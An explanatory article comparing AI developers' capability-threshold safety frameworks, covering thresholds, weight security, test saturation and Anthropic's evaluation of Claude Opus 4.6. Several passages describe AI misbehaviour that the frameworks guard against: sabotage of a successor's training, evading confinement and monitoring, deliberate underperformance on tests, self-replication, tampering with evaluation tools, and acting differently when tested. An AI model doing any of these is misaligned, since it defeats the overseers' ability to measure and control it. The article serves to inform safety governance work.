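# Capability-threshold safety frameworks: what AI developers promise in advance about risks that have not yet appeared

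## What is a capability-threshold safety framework?

A capability-threshold safety framework is a policy in which a company that trains advanced AI models commits in advance to precautions against dangers its models do not yet pose. The company names particular abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and states what protections it will have in place if one of its models gains them. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Within eight months, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had published its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework. "Safety framework" is the general term for these policies.

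Safety rules usually come after an accident, or at least after someone has studied the hazard closely. AI developers wanted rules for hazards nobody had seen yet. Explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described the problem as how to address risks that are absent when a company writes its policy but could emerge quickly as the technology advances. In September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code, operate a computer and carry out long sequences of actions on their own, and Anthropic believes each of these abilities brought new risks. A rule written for the chat programs of 2023 would have missed most of these risks, while a rule based on guesses about 2026 could have heavily burdened models that turned out to be harmless.

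### The if-then commitment

In a capability-threshold safety framework, an AI developer makes a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, defined it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also promises to delay the model's release or further development, if necessary, until the mitigations are ready. Without that second promise, a company could release a dangerous model before finishing its safeguards and still call them a priority.

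Suppose a developer worries that a future model could teach people with no training in computer security to shut down a town's water supply. The threshold is a description of that ability, such as "the model can guide a novice to take control of the pumps at a small waterworks." For the test, the developer builds a replica of a waterworks' network, recruits thirty novices, gives half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and counts how many in each group get in. The safeguard is whatever the developer has promised to have ready if the group with the model does much better, such as a filter that blocks such requests and strong security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the test comes back positive in March and the filter will not work until June, the delay is the developer's promise to hold the release until June.

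Both safeguards are necessary because anyone who holds the weights can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests and run the model without the filter. Karnofsky's own example, on chemical and biological weapons, is stricter about delay than the waterworks case. In that example, a developer that cannot secure a model with the dangerous ability should not even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development when the first warning signs appear.

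Testing whether a model has reached the threshold is usually difficult. An experiment that measured the real danger would be slow and, for a biological weapon, unthinkable, so developers mostly rely on easier substitutes such as exam questions. A model that fails an easy test is probably a long way from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not have reached it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the promise takes effect when tests show the dangerous ability is near. The waterworks developer might start requiring the filter once a model can pass a written exam on industrial control systems, without waiting for evidence that a novice could use the model to tamper with a real pump.

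### Why the trigger is an ability

The policies apply to frontier models. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) define these as highly capable general-purpose systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models. A frontier model from 2023 would therefore be well behind the frontier now.

Developers train a frontier model on an enormous quantity of data, rather than programming its skills one at a time, and then test it to find out what it can do. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), who runs Anthropic, told the governments there that general improvement was predictable because it followed the amount of computation available for training, which was then growing eightfold a year. He said it was very hard to predict when any specific skill would emerge,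 including a dangerous one. He asked them to imagine a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of spontaneously sprouting a rocket boost.

AI progress has since sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, based on the research group's index of the best models' capabilities. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR, which tests advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). These findings mean that a developer has less time between an early warning and the threshold, but they concern overall progress and don't show that a particular dangerous skill will appear suddenly.

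If nobody can tell when a skill will arrive, a rule tied to a date will take effect too early or too late. A rule tied to training computation is easier to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. The EU's AI Act has a threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the US government's AI Diffusion Framework had one at 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. But exceeding it does not show whether a model could help with a weapon. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends using computation only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and then using tests of ability to inform the choice of safeguards.

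Size also doesn't reflect improvements that need little extra computation. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) counted a model as having a dangerous ability if further work costing less than 1 percent as much as the original training could bring it out. The frameworks do use computation to schedule tests. In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning, the extra training a model gets after its main run.

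### How the frameworks spread

METR supplied the idea. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, the group grew out of the evaluation work of the Alignment Research Center, where it went by the name ARC Evals. Its proposal, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the thinking. METR asked each developer to settle five matters:

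- limits, meaning the observations that would show it is unsafe to go on;
- the protections it needs to contain the risk;
- how it will evaluate models so as to catch warning signs promptly;
- its response, including whether it is prepared to pause;
- accountability, so that others can check whether it kept its word.

METR expected that voluntary promises would not be enough, and described them as a first step companies could take on their own before regulation came.

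The proposal is dated 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect, but Anthropic had worked from the same ideas and thanked ARC Evals for its advice. The British government had also encouraged developers, asking them to publish their safety policies before the summit it was hosting that November, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*.

Anthropic borrowed the structure of its framework from the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) is a set of safeguards, stricter than the one below it, and Anthropic committed to pause if its models' capabilities advanced faster than it could meet the required safeguards. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens, the higher ASLs were for systems nobody had built. Anthropic admitted to "building the airplane while flying it" and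 at first worked out only ASL-2, for the models of the time, and ASL-3, for the next level of risk. It promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any model that needed ASL-3.

OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the company would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk, before and after safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below. The company has since reduced the scale to two thresholds, High and Critical.

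Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed on 17 May 2024, with thresholds that the company calls Critical Capability Levels. If a model set off the early-warning tests before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", so the framework does not commit it to pausing. Karnofsky pointed out another gap, which was that Google DeepMind would choose safeguards case by case, while the other two companies had matched particular safeguards to particular thresholds.

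The idea spread beyond three companies four days later, when sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Zhipu AI of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. Each developer promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

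### What the policies have in common

In August 2024, the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed three detailed policies. METR counted twelve in March 2025, just after the Seoul deadline. The December 2025 edition, the latest to give a total, counted policies from the same twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. By then, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories, so twelve of twenty had done what they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no such policy, including Zhipu AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and France's Mistral AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

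METR also checked the twelve policies for nine elements:

| Element | Policies that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Oversight and accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
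| Tests designed to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

Every company promises safeguards and oversight, but fewer include the elements that turn a list of good practices into an if-then commitment. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds as METR defines them, and only six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The dangers the frameworks cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

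METR's table records only whether a framework contains an element, which is a low bar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that graded twelve frameworks, found the commitments so vague that it is hard to predict what a company will do or to determine afterwards whether it did what it promised. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. The frameworks also keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's at version 3.4, the ninth version since 2023. METR's December 2025 tally predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which presented part of the company's plans as public goals instead of hard commitments. Some jurisdictions, including California and the EU, now require large developers to have a framework.

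### Preparation or admission

Capability-threshold frameworks can be read as precautions against risks that may never appear, much as a school holds fire drills without expecting a fire. Google DeepMind aimed to have its first framework working by early 2025, which it thought "should be well before these risks materialize". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the company's task as tracking certain abilities to "prepare in advance". The people who designed the if-then commitment wanted it to suit skeptics as well as the worried. Karnofsky wrote that a company can adopt one without any agreement that major risks are imminent. Somebody who expects dangerous models soon will expect strong safeguards soon, while somebody who thinks the danger is imaginary will expect to pay for little beyond some testing. The publication Transformer made the same case for if-then rules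 in public policy, because they impose no restrictions until there is evidence for them and let development continue if the dangerous abilities never appear.

Other passages sound more like an admission that danger is coming. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its ASL-3 requirements would be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two, and saw a real risk that the next generation of models could need them. Amodei told the summit that the threats were likely to become very serious at an unknown point in the near future. He had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the policy for three months, and one of his co-founders had spent half, which suggests they did not consider the risk remote. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon, when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that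 the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed. These are two people's accounts of what they and their colleagues believe, and no company has written this in its framework.

An if-then promise doesn't include the probability that its condition will be met, so a company that thinks a threshold is two years away could sign the same text as one that thinks no model will ever reach it. How close a developer set the thresholds to the models it already had, and what it did once a model reached one, are better evidence of what it expects.

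## What do the frameworks say must happen, and when?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all rewritten the frameworks they first published in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current Google DeepMind policy, reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025 and will probably be replaced soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after a coming model, Astra, neared one of its thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still relied on the existing thresholds.

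Anthropic and OpenAI also keep separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is its official framework under California's frontier AI law and its public summary for the EU's code of practice. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

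### From a threat to a threshold

To set a threshold, a developer starts with a threat model, looks for the step that stops people from causing the harm today, and describes the AI capability that would get them past it. Google traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines each Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm.

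Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, for example, is based on its view that the main barrier to developing them is expertise that only a few hundred people in the world have. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from the best programs. A model meets the threshold if it could take the place of one of those few hundred specialists in helping this team develop a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model that only saved the team money would not meet the threshold, because the team lacks expertise rather than money.

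Uplift also needs a point of comparison. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world in which the best AI models date from 2023. Without a fixed comparison, a developer could measure each model against the one before it, and ten small improvements might add up to a dangerous ability even if each one seemed minor.

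Only OpenAI puts a number on the harm. It counts as severe the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It also has five criteria, partly inspired by Meta's framework, for deciding which dangers to track at all. The danger must be:

- plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the model's ability to severe harm;
- measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm;
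- severe, by the definition above;
- net new, so that nobody could have done the same thing at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. OpenAI made them a "research category", an area where it promises to work on threat models and tests but sets no threshold. The other research categories are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication, and attempts by a model to undermine its own safeguards.

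Requiring thresholds to be measurable makes sense, because a threshold that nobody can test for would never trigger anything. But the requirement leaves some of the least understood dangers without a threshold, which is a weakness in a policy about dangers that haven't appeared yet.

### Which dangers have a threshold

OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model would be High if it removed the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by finding and exploiting useful software flaws automatically. It would be Critical if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad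 goal.

Google's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) are for severe harm. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe. One TCL covers smaller attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other covers models with enough situational awareness, and enough ability to evade basic oversight, that Google "cannot rule out" them significantly undermining human control.

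Anthropic has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. The sabotage threshold applies to AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets, that people rely on heavily, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. Because it depends partly on how people use a model, a company could cross it by giving more access to a model it already has. Anthropic expects the sabotage threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors.

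| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | One threshold | High | One CCL and one TCL |
| New chemical or biological weapons | One threshold | Critical | No separate level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Research category | Same CCL and TCL as for chemical and biological weapons |
| Cyberattack | None | High and Critical | One CCL |
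| Manipulation of people | None | None since 2025 | One CCL, labeled exploratory |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Two CCLs |
| A model that undermines human control | One threshold | Research categories | One TCL |

Anthropic's table has no threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model because of its hacking ability, but the same ability alone would not take a model across any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most and handles other concerns elsewhere, for example in its usage policy. Hacking skill could still count toward the sabotage threshold, since a model that can break into computer systems has more ways to interfere with its developer's work.

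OpenAI and Google made opposite choices about manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risks didn't fit its criteria, and it believes many of them need society-wide solutions. It still prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Google has a critical capability level (CCL) for models that can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, but warns that the research is young and the level may change a lot.

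All three companies have thresholds for automated AI research, but they set them at quite different levels. OpenAI rates a model High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical means that AI can do all of the research, shown either by an AI agent that is better than human research scientists or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model reaches Google's lower CCL if it substantially accelerates AI progress compared with historical rates. It reaches the higher one if it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

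Anthropic's threshold is met either when models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Suppose a developer normally uses three times as much computation each year and gets three times as much out of each unit, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, it would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A new generation of models would then take half as long as before. OpenAI's threshold is one-fifth as long, so Anthropic would probably reach its threshold well before OpenAI did, although the two companies measure progress differently.

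Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since rewriting its framework in February 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Since July, the company has not counted the threshold as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. An expected doubling does count. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US securities regulators in November 2026 that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

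### Guarding the weights

Most of the safeguards that the thresholds trigger are either limits on what people can do with a model or protection for its weights. For the weights, Google and Anthropic use a scale from RAND, an American research institute. It ranks security by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop:

- Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
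- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 stops most routine operations by the world's leading hacking organizations, such as state intelligence agencies.
- SL5 stops most of the top-priority operations of the most capable of those organizations.

Google adopts the goals of these levels but not the specific measures RAND suggests for reaching them. For weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, it recommends its own level, 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. The additions may include background checks, a team that watches for insider threats, and staff who can respond to an incident at any hour. For models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, Google recommends SL3, which may include preventing any one person from accessing the weights on their own. It recommends SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research.

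Google doesn't automatically recommend the strictest security level, because heavy security slows a company's own researchers. Google thinks the groups that would gain the most from a model's help with biological weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the model. A state might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks, but Google expects automated defense and social adaptation to limit the damage. The argument about biological weapons is incomplete, because a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish them for weaker groups to use. Google considers a leak potentially "highly damaging".

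Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly SL4 on RAND's scale once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate research. It would adjust that level to the strongest likely attackers that don't follow a credible safety regime of their own. OpenAI lists practices for High models instead of using RAND's scale, including encryption, strict access limits, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. An auditor can check whether OpenAI follows these practices, but that doesn't establish which attackers it could keep out.

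### One model under three policies

Suppose a developer's next model could help someone with a bachelor's degree in biology make a known biological agent. The three companies describe this danger in similar terms. Anthropic refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds" and gives an undergraduate science degree as an example. OpenAI refers to a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google refers more broadly to "low to medium resourced actors".

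OpenAI would rate the model High. Some of its duties would start early, because it promises suitable security controls while a High model is still in development, and starts work on other safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. Its own employees could use the model before the safeguards against misuse were ready. Outsiders could not. To release it, OpenAI would have to be confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It might argue that:

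- users can't get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules);
- monitoring would catch misuse before the harm reached an unacceptable scale;
- only people it has good reason to trust will have access.

OpenAI can use any of these arguments or combine them, as long as it covers every plausible known way of causing the harm. For example, it might give a few vetted laboratories the full model and give everyone else a version that refuses dangerous requests.

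At Google, the model's level would depend on the likely harm. If the model could lead to severe harm, it would reach the CCL, and Google would need a safety case, meaning an argument, which others can assess, that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the harm would be significant but not severe, the model would reach only the TCL. Google would still have to add safeguards and judge the remaining risk before release, but it would not need a safety case. Google has no recommended security level for TCLs. In either case, it could let employees use the model first, because it believes background checks and access limits are enough to prevent misuse by its own staff.

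Anthropic already has the safeguards its policy requires for such a model, because it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, and it promises to maintain or improve them. They include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security for the weights. These safeguards would also cover the new model. The policy contains no separate promise to hold this model back if they proved too weak, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause to make its models safer.

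Anthropic also recommends that every frontier developer at this threshold be able to make a strong argument that its model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use its products or steal the weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

The companies also disagree about insiders. Google's level 2+ protects against them, while Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. Anthropic reasoned that the danger in this threat model comes from many people getting unguarded access, which is more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through a theft. It also thought that few employees could steal a model.

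### Before release, or sooner

A model that can help with biological weapons is dangerous mainly once outsiders can use it. But a model that could escape its developer's control, or rapidly build its own successor, is dangerous while it is still inside the company, so a rule that takes effect only at release would come too late.

At the High level, OpenAI addresses misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, mainly through its cybersecurity category. If a model could get past the systems that confine and monitor it, OpenAI might lose the ability to track any other risk. So it requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model with High cyber ability on a large scale inside the company. High ability in AI research triggers only security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objected that cybersecurity was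 the only category to trigger safeguards against misalignment, and found the proposed safeguards inadequate. OpenAI partly fills the gap with its research category on long-range autonomy, which lists a report on such safeguards as a possible response for any model rated High or above.

If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework contains no such standard, because OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported the first signs that Astra might be Critical on 18 August 2026, while the company was still revising the framework.

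Google's rules for AI research cover risky internal use as well as release. Before its employees use a model that has reached one of these CCLs to automate AI research or build internal security systems, Google must judge that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It can continue developing the model without those safeguards, but only if it is satisfied with the security of the weights. For the TCL on human control, Google promises to assess the risk periodically. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

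Anthropic's plan for automated research is mostly a list of projects. The company will explore unconventional ways to protect itself against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will also log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". It will test its models for signs of misalignment. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry go further, with controls that even a company's chief executive would find hard to get around.

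Anthropic has completed one of the projects, in which it had promised to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it built an automated system for this, compared the system with bounties it had run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October, nearly three months early. The goal covered only the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

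None of these measures involves waiting for anything. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's February 2026 version, the research organization GovAI summed up Anthropic's commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects that aren't hard commitments.

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently added checks that their frameworks lack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and postponed that training from November to January. These checks come earlier than most of the duties in the frameworks, but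 the companies could drop them without changing the frameworks.

### Will, expect and recommend

Anthropic's policy has a table that lists what the company "will" do in one column and what a frontier developer "should" do in the next. Anthropic can't promise to follow the second column unilaterally. The columns are close for known biological weapons but far apart for new ones. In the latter case, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on the threat, while its advice for the industry would probably require SL4. Anthropic could therefore comply fully with its policy while protecting a model that poses this threat less than it thinks the danger requires.

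Google's security levels are also recommendations, addressed to the whole field. Google can continue with a model that has reached a CCL if the weights have the recommended level of protection, if it judges their protection adequate for some other reason (such as that other developers protect similar models no better), or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The levels are specific enough for an outsider to notice when Google falls below one, but that wouldn't necessarily break the policy.

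OpenAI uses firmer verbs. It "requires" safeguards and will "halt" development. But it doesn't define how small a risk must be to count as "sufficiently" minimized, and it describes its lists of safeguards as illustrative. The critique of the 2025 text concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not set the level of assurance it needed. The critique also found the new framework clearer than the old one about how tests and safeguards fit together, and much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company.

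The companies can reasonably reply that they can't describe good safeguards for models they haven't built. Anthropic's earlier policies listed specific controls for future models, an approach it found "overly rigid". It now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make, though it concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. It would like independent bodies or governments to judge those arguments, but for now each company judges its own.

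## How does a developer decide that a model has crossed a threshold?

A threshold is a description in words, and a developer has to decide from imperfect evidence whether a model fits it. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a useful case because Anthropic published detailed test results and had difficulty deciding whether the model had crossed two thresholds, one for biological weapons and one for automated AI research.

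### From test to verdict

Anthropic starts testing while a model is still in training. Its *System Card* (2026), the public account of the tests on Opus 4.6, describes testing several snapshots of the model, including "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses a question about viruses may still be able to answer it, and someone who steals or jailbreaks the model could get that answer. Some snapshots did better at biology and others at hacking or autonomous work, so Anthropic counted the highest score any of them reached.

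Developers run automated tests first because they are quick. Most are rule-out tests, in which a low score shows that the model lacks the ability but a high score does not prove that the model has it. Rule-in tests set a higher bar, and a pass is evidence that the model has the ability. Anthropic uses a pair of virology tasks for both purposes. A score under 50 percent rules out the ability that calls for ASL-3, a score over 80 percent counts as evidence for it, and anything in between calls for more testing. Opus 4.6 scored 79 percent on one task and 90 percent on the other.

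Next, experts probe the model in long conversations, a practice AI companies call red-teaming. More than a dozen virologists, immunologists and other specialists questioned Opus 4.6 about every stage of a biological attack. They found it fast at summarizing research and producing ideas, but overconfident, prone to inventing citations, and poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones.

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't, which comes closer to measuring the real danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a version in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps in an attack. Trials are slow, so Anthropic ran its trials for Opus 4.6 on an earlier snapshot of the model and used automated tests to check that the released model had similar abilities.

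Anthropic's specialist teams then summarize the evidence in a report, and a separate internal team writes a critique of it. Both documents go to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two people make the decision and aren't required to follow any test score. The chief executive also has a commercial interest in selling the company's products.

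The testers also depended on the model they were testing. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to test it, analyze the results and fix problems. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk, because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. But it acknowledged that a misaligned model could interfere with the tools used to measure it.

### Why tests can miss an ability

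A model's score depends on how hard the testers try to get its best work. For example, they can have it reason step by step before answering, or let it try several times and keep the best attempt. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques like these, although it thought they were unlikely to have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

A model's test results also depend on the software around it. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of machine-learning code run faster. Its best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard tools and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 8 hours for a 200-fold speedup and 40 hours for a 300-fold one. By that estimate, the model did about a day of expert work with the standard tools and more than a week's worth with the experimental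 ones, so a developer that tried only the standard tools would have badly underestimated it.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so a reassuring result may not reflect what it would do in ordinary use.

Safety buffers were meant to allow for such errors and for the growth of a model's abilities between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that tests had to trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous ability. Suppose a developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that falls just short of triggering the warning at one test will trigger it at the next, when it is still somewhat short of the dangerous ability.

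It was hard to know what test score corresponds to "six times short", because a developer would have to predict how a model's abilities grow with more computation and exactly where the danger begins. In 2024, Anthropic found that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. It rewrote the policy that October, explaining in the changelog that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

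The new version required Anthropic to make a case that the model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, with informal estimates of what further scaling would add. Anthropic set the interval between full assessments at a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of later improvements. The previous three-month limit had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well. These are sensible reasons, but the change made the policy harder to check. The company can argue for its own reading of "sufficiently far", whereas an outsider could ask whether it had met a sixfold buffer.

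### What a passed test is worth

Some arithmetic shows why a high score can mean so little. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. Its test has a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning that 90 percent of models with the ability pass. But 20 percent of models without the ability pass as well. For 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail |
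|---|---|---|
| 100 models with the ability | 90 | 10 |
| 900 models without it | 180 | 720 |

Of the 270 models that pass, 90 have the ability, so a pass raises the probability that a model has it from 10 percent to 33 percent. A model that passes is still twice as likely to lack the ability as to have it. Of the 730 that fail, only 10 have the ability, so a fail lowers the probability to about 1.4 percent, which nearly rules it out.

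Now suppose that models have improved in general, and 90 percent of those without the dangerous ability pass too. Then 90 of the 100 models with the ability pass, as do 810 of the 900 without it. The probability that a model has the ability after it passes is 90 in 900, or 10 percent, the same as before the test. It is also 10 percent after a fail. Researchers call such a test saturated, and running it again gives no new information about whether a model has the ability.

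### The zone of ambiguity in biology

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to argue that it was high.

For example, Opus 4.6 scored 48 percent on a set of virology questions with images, on which human experts average 22 percent. It was also Anthropic's first model to exceed the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a computational biology set. Anthropic concluded that its automated tests for the next biological threshold, which at the time covered help to state weapons programs, were largely saturated, so it relied on red-teaming and uplift trials instead.

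The trials are more informative, but their results are still ambiguous. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives average scores of 25 percent for the internet-only group and 63 percent for the group with Opus 4. The second score was 2.53 times the first, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times.

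The model therefore fell short of the 70 percent threshold (2.8 × 25), but the threshold was within the margin of error. The score was 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 76 percent. However, every participant made at least one critical error. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, produced an uplift of only 1.7 times, and Anthropic was comfortable ruling out the dangerous ability in that model.

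Anthropic ran two further trials on Opus 4.6, both with experts. In the first, it split twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology into two groups and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological methods. The group with the model scored about twice as high as the group with only the internet. Before the trial, Anthropic had said it would also need to see at least some participants fully succeed. The graders didn't broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to work.

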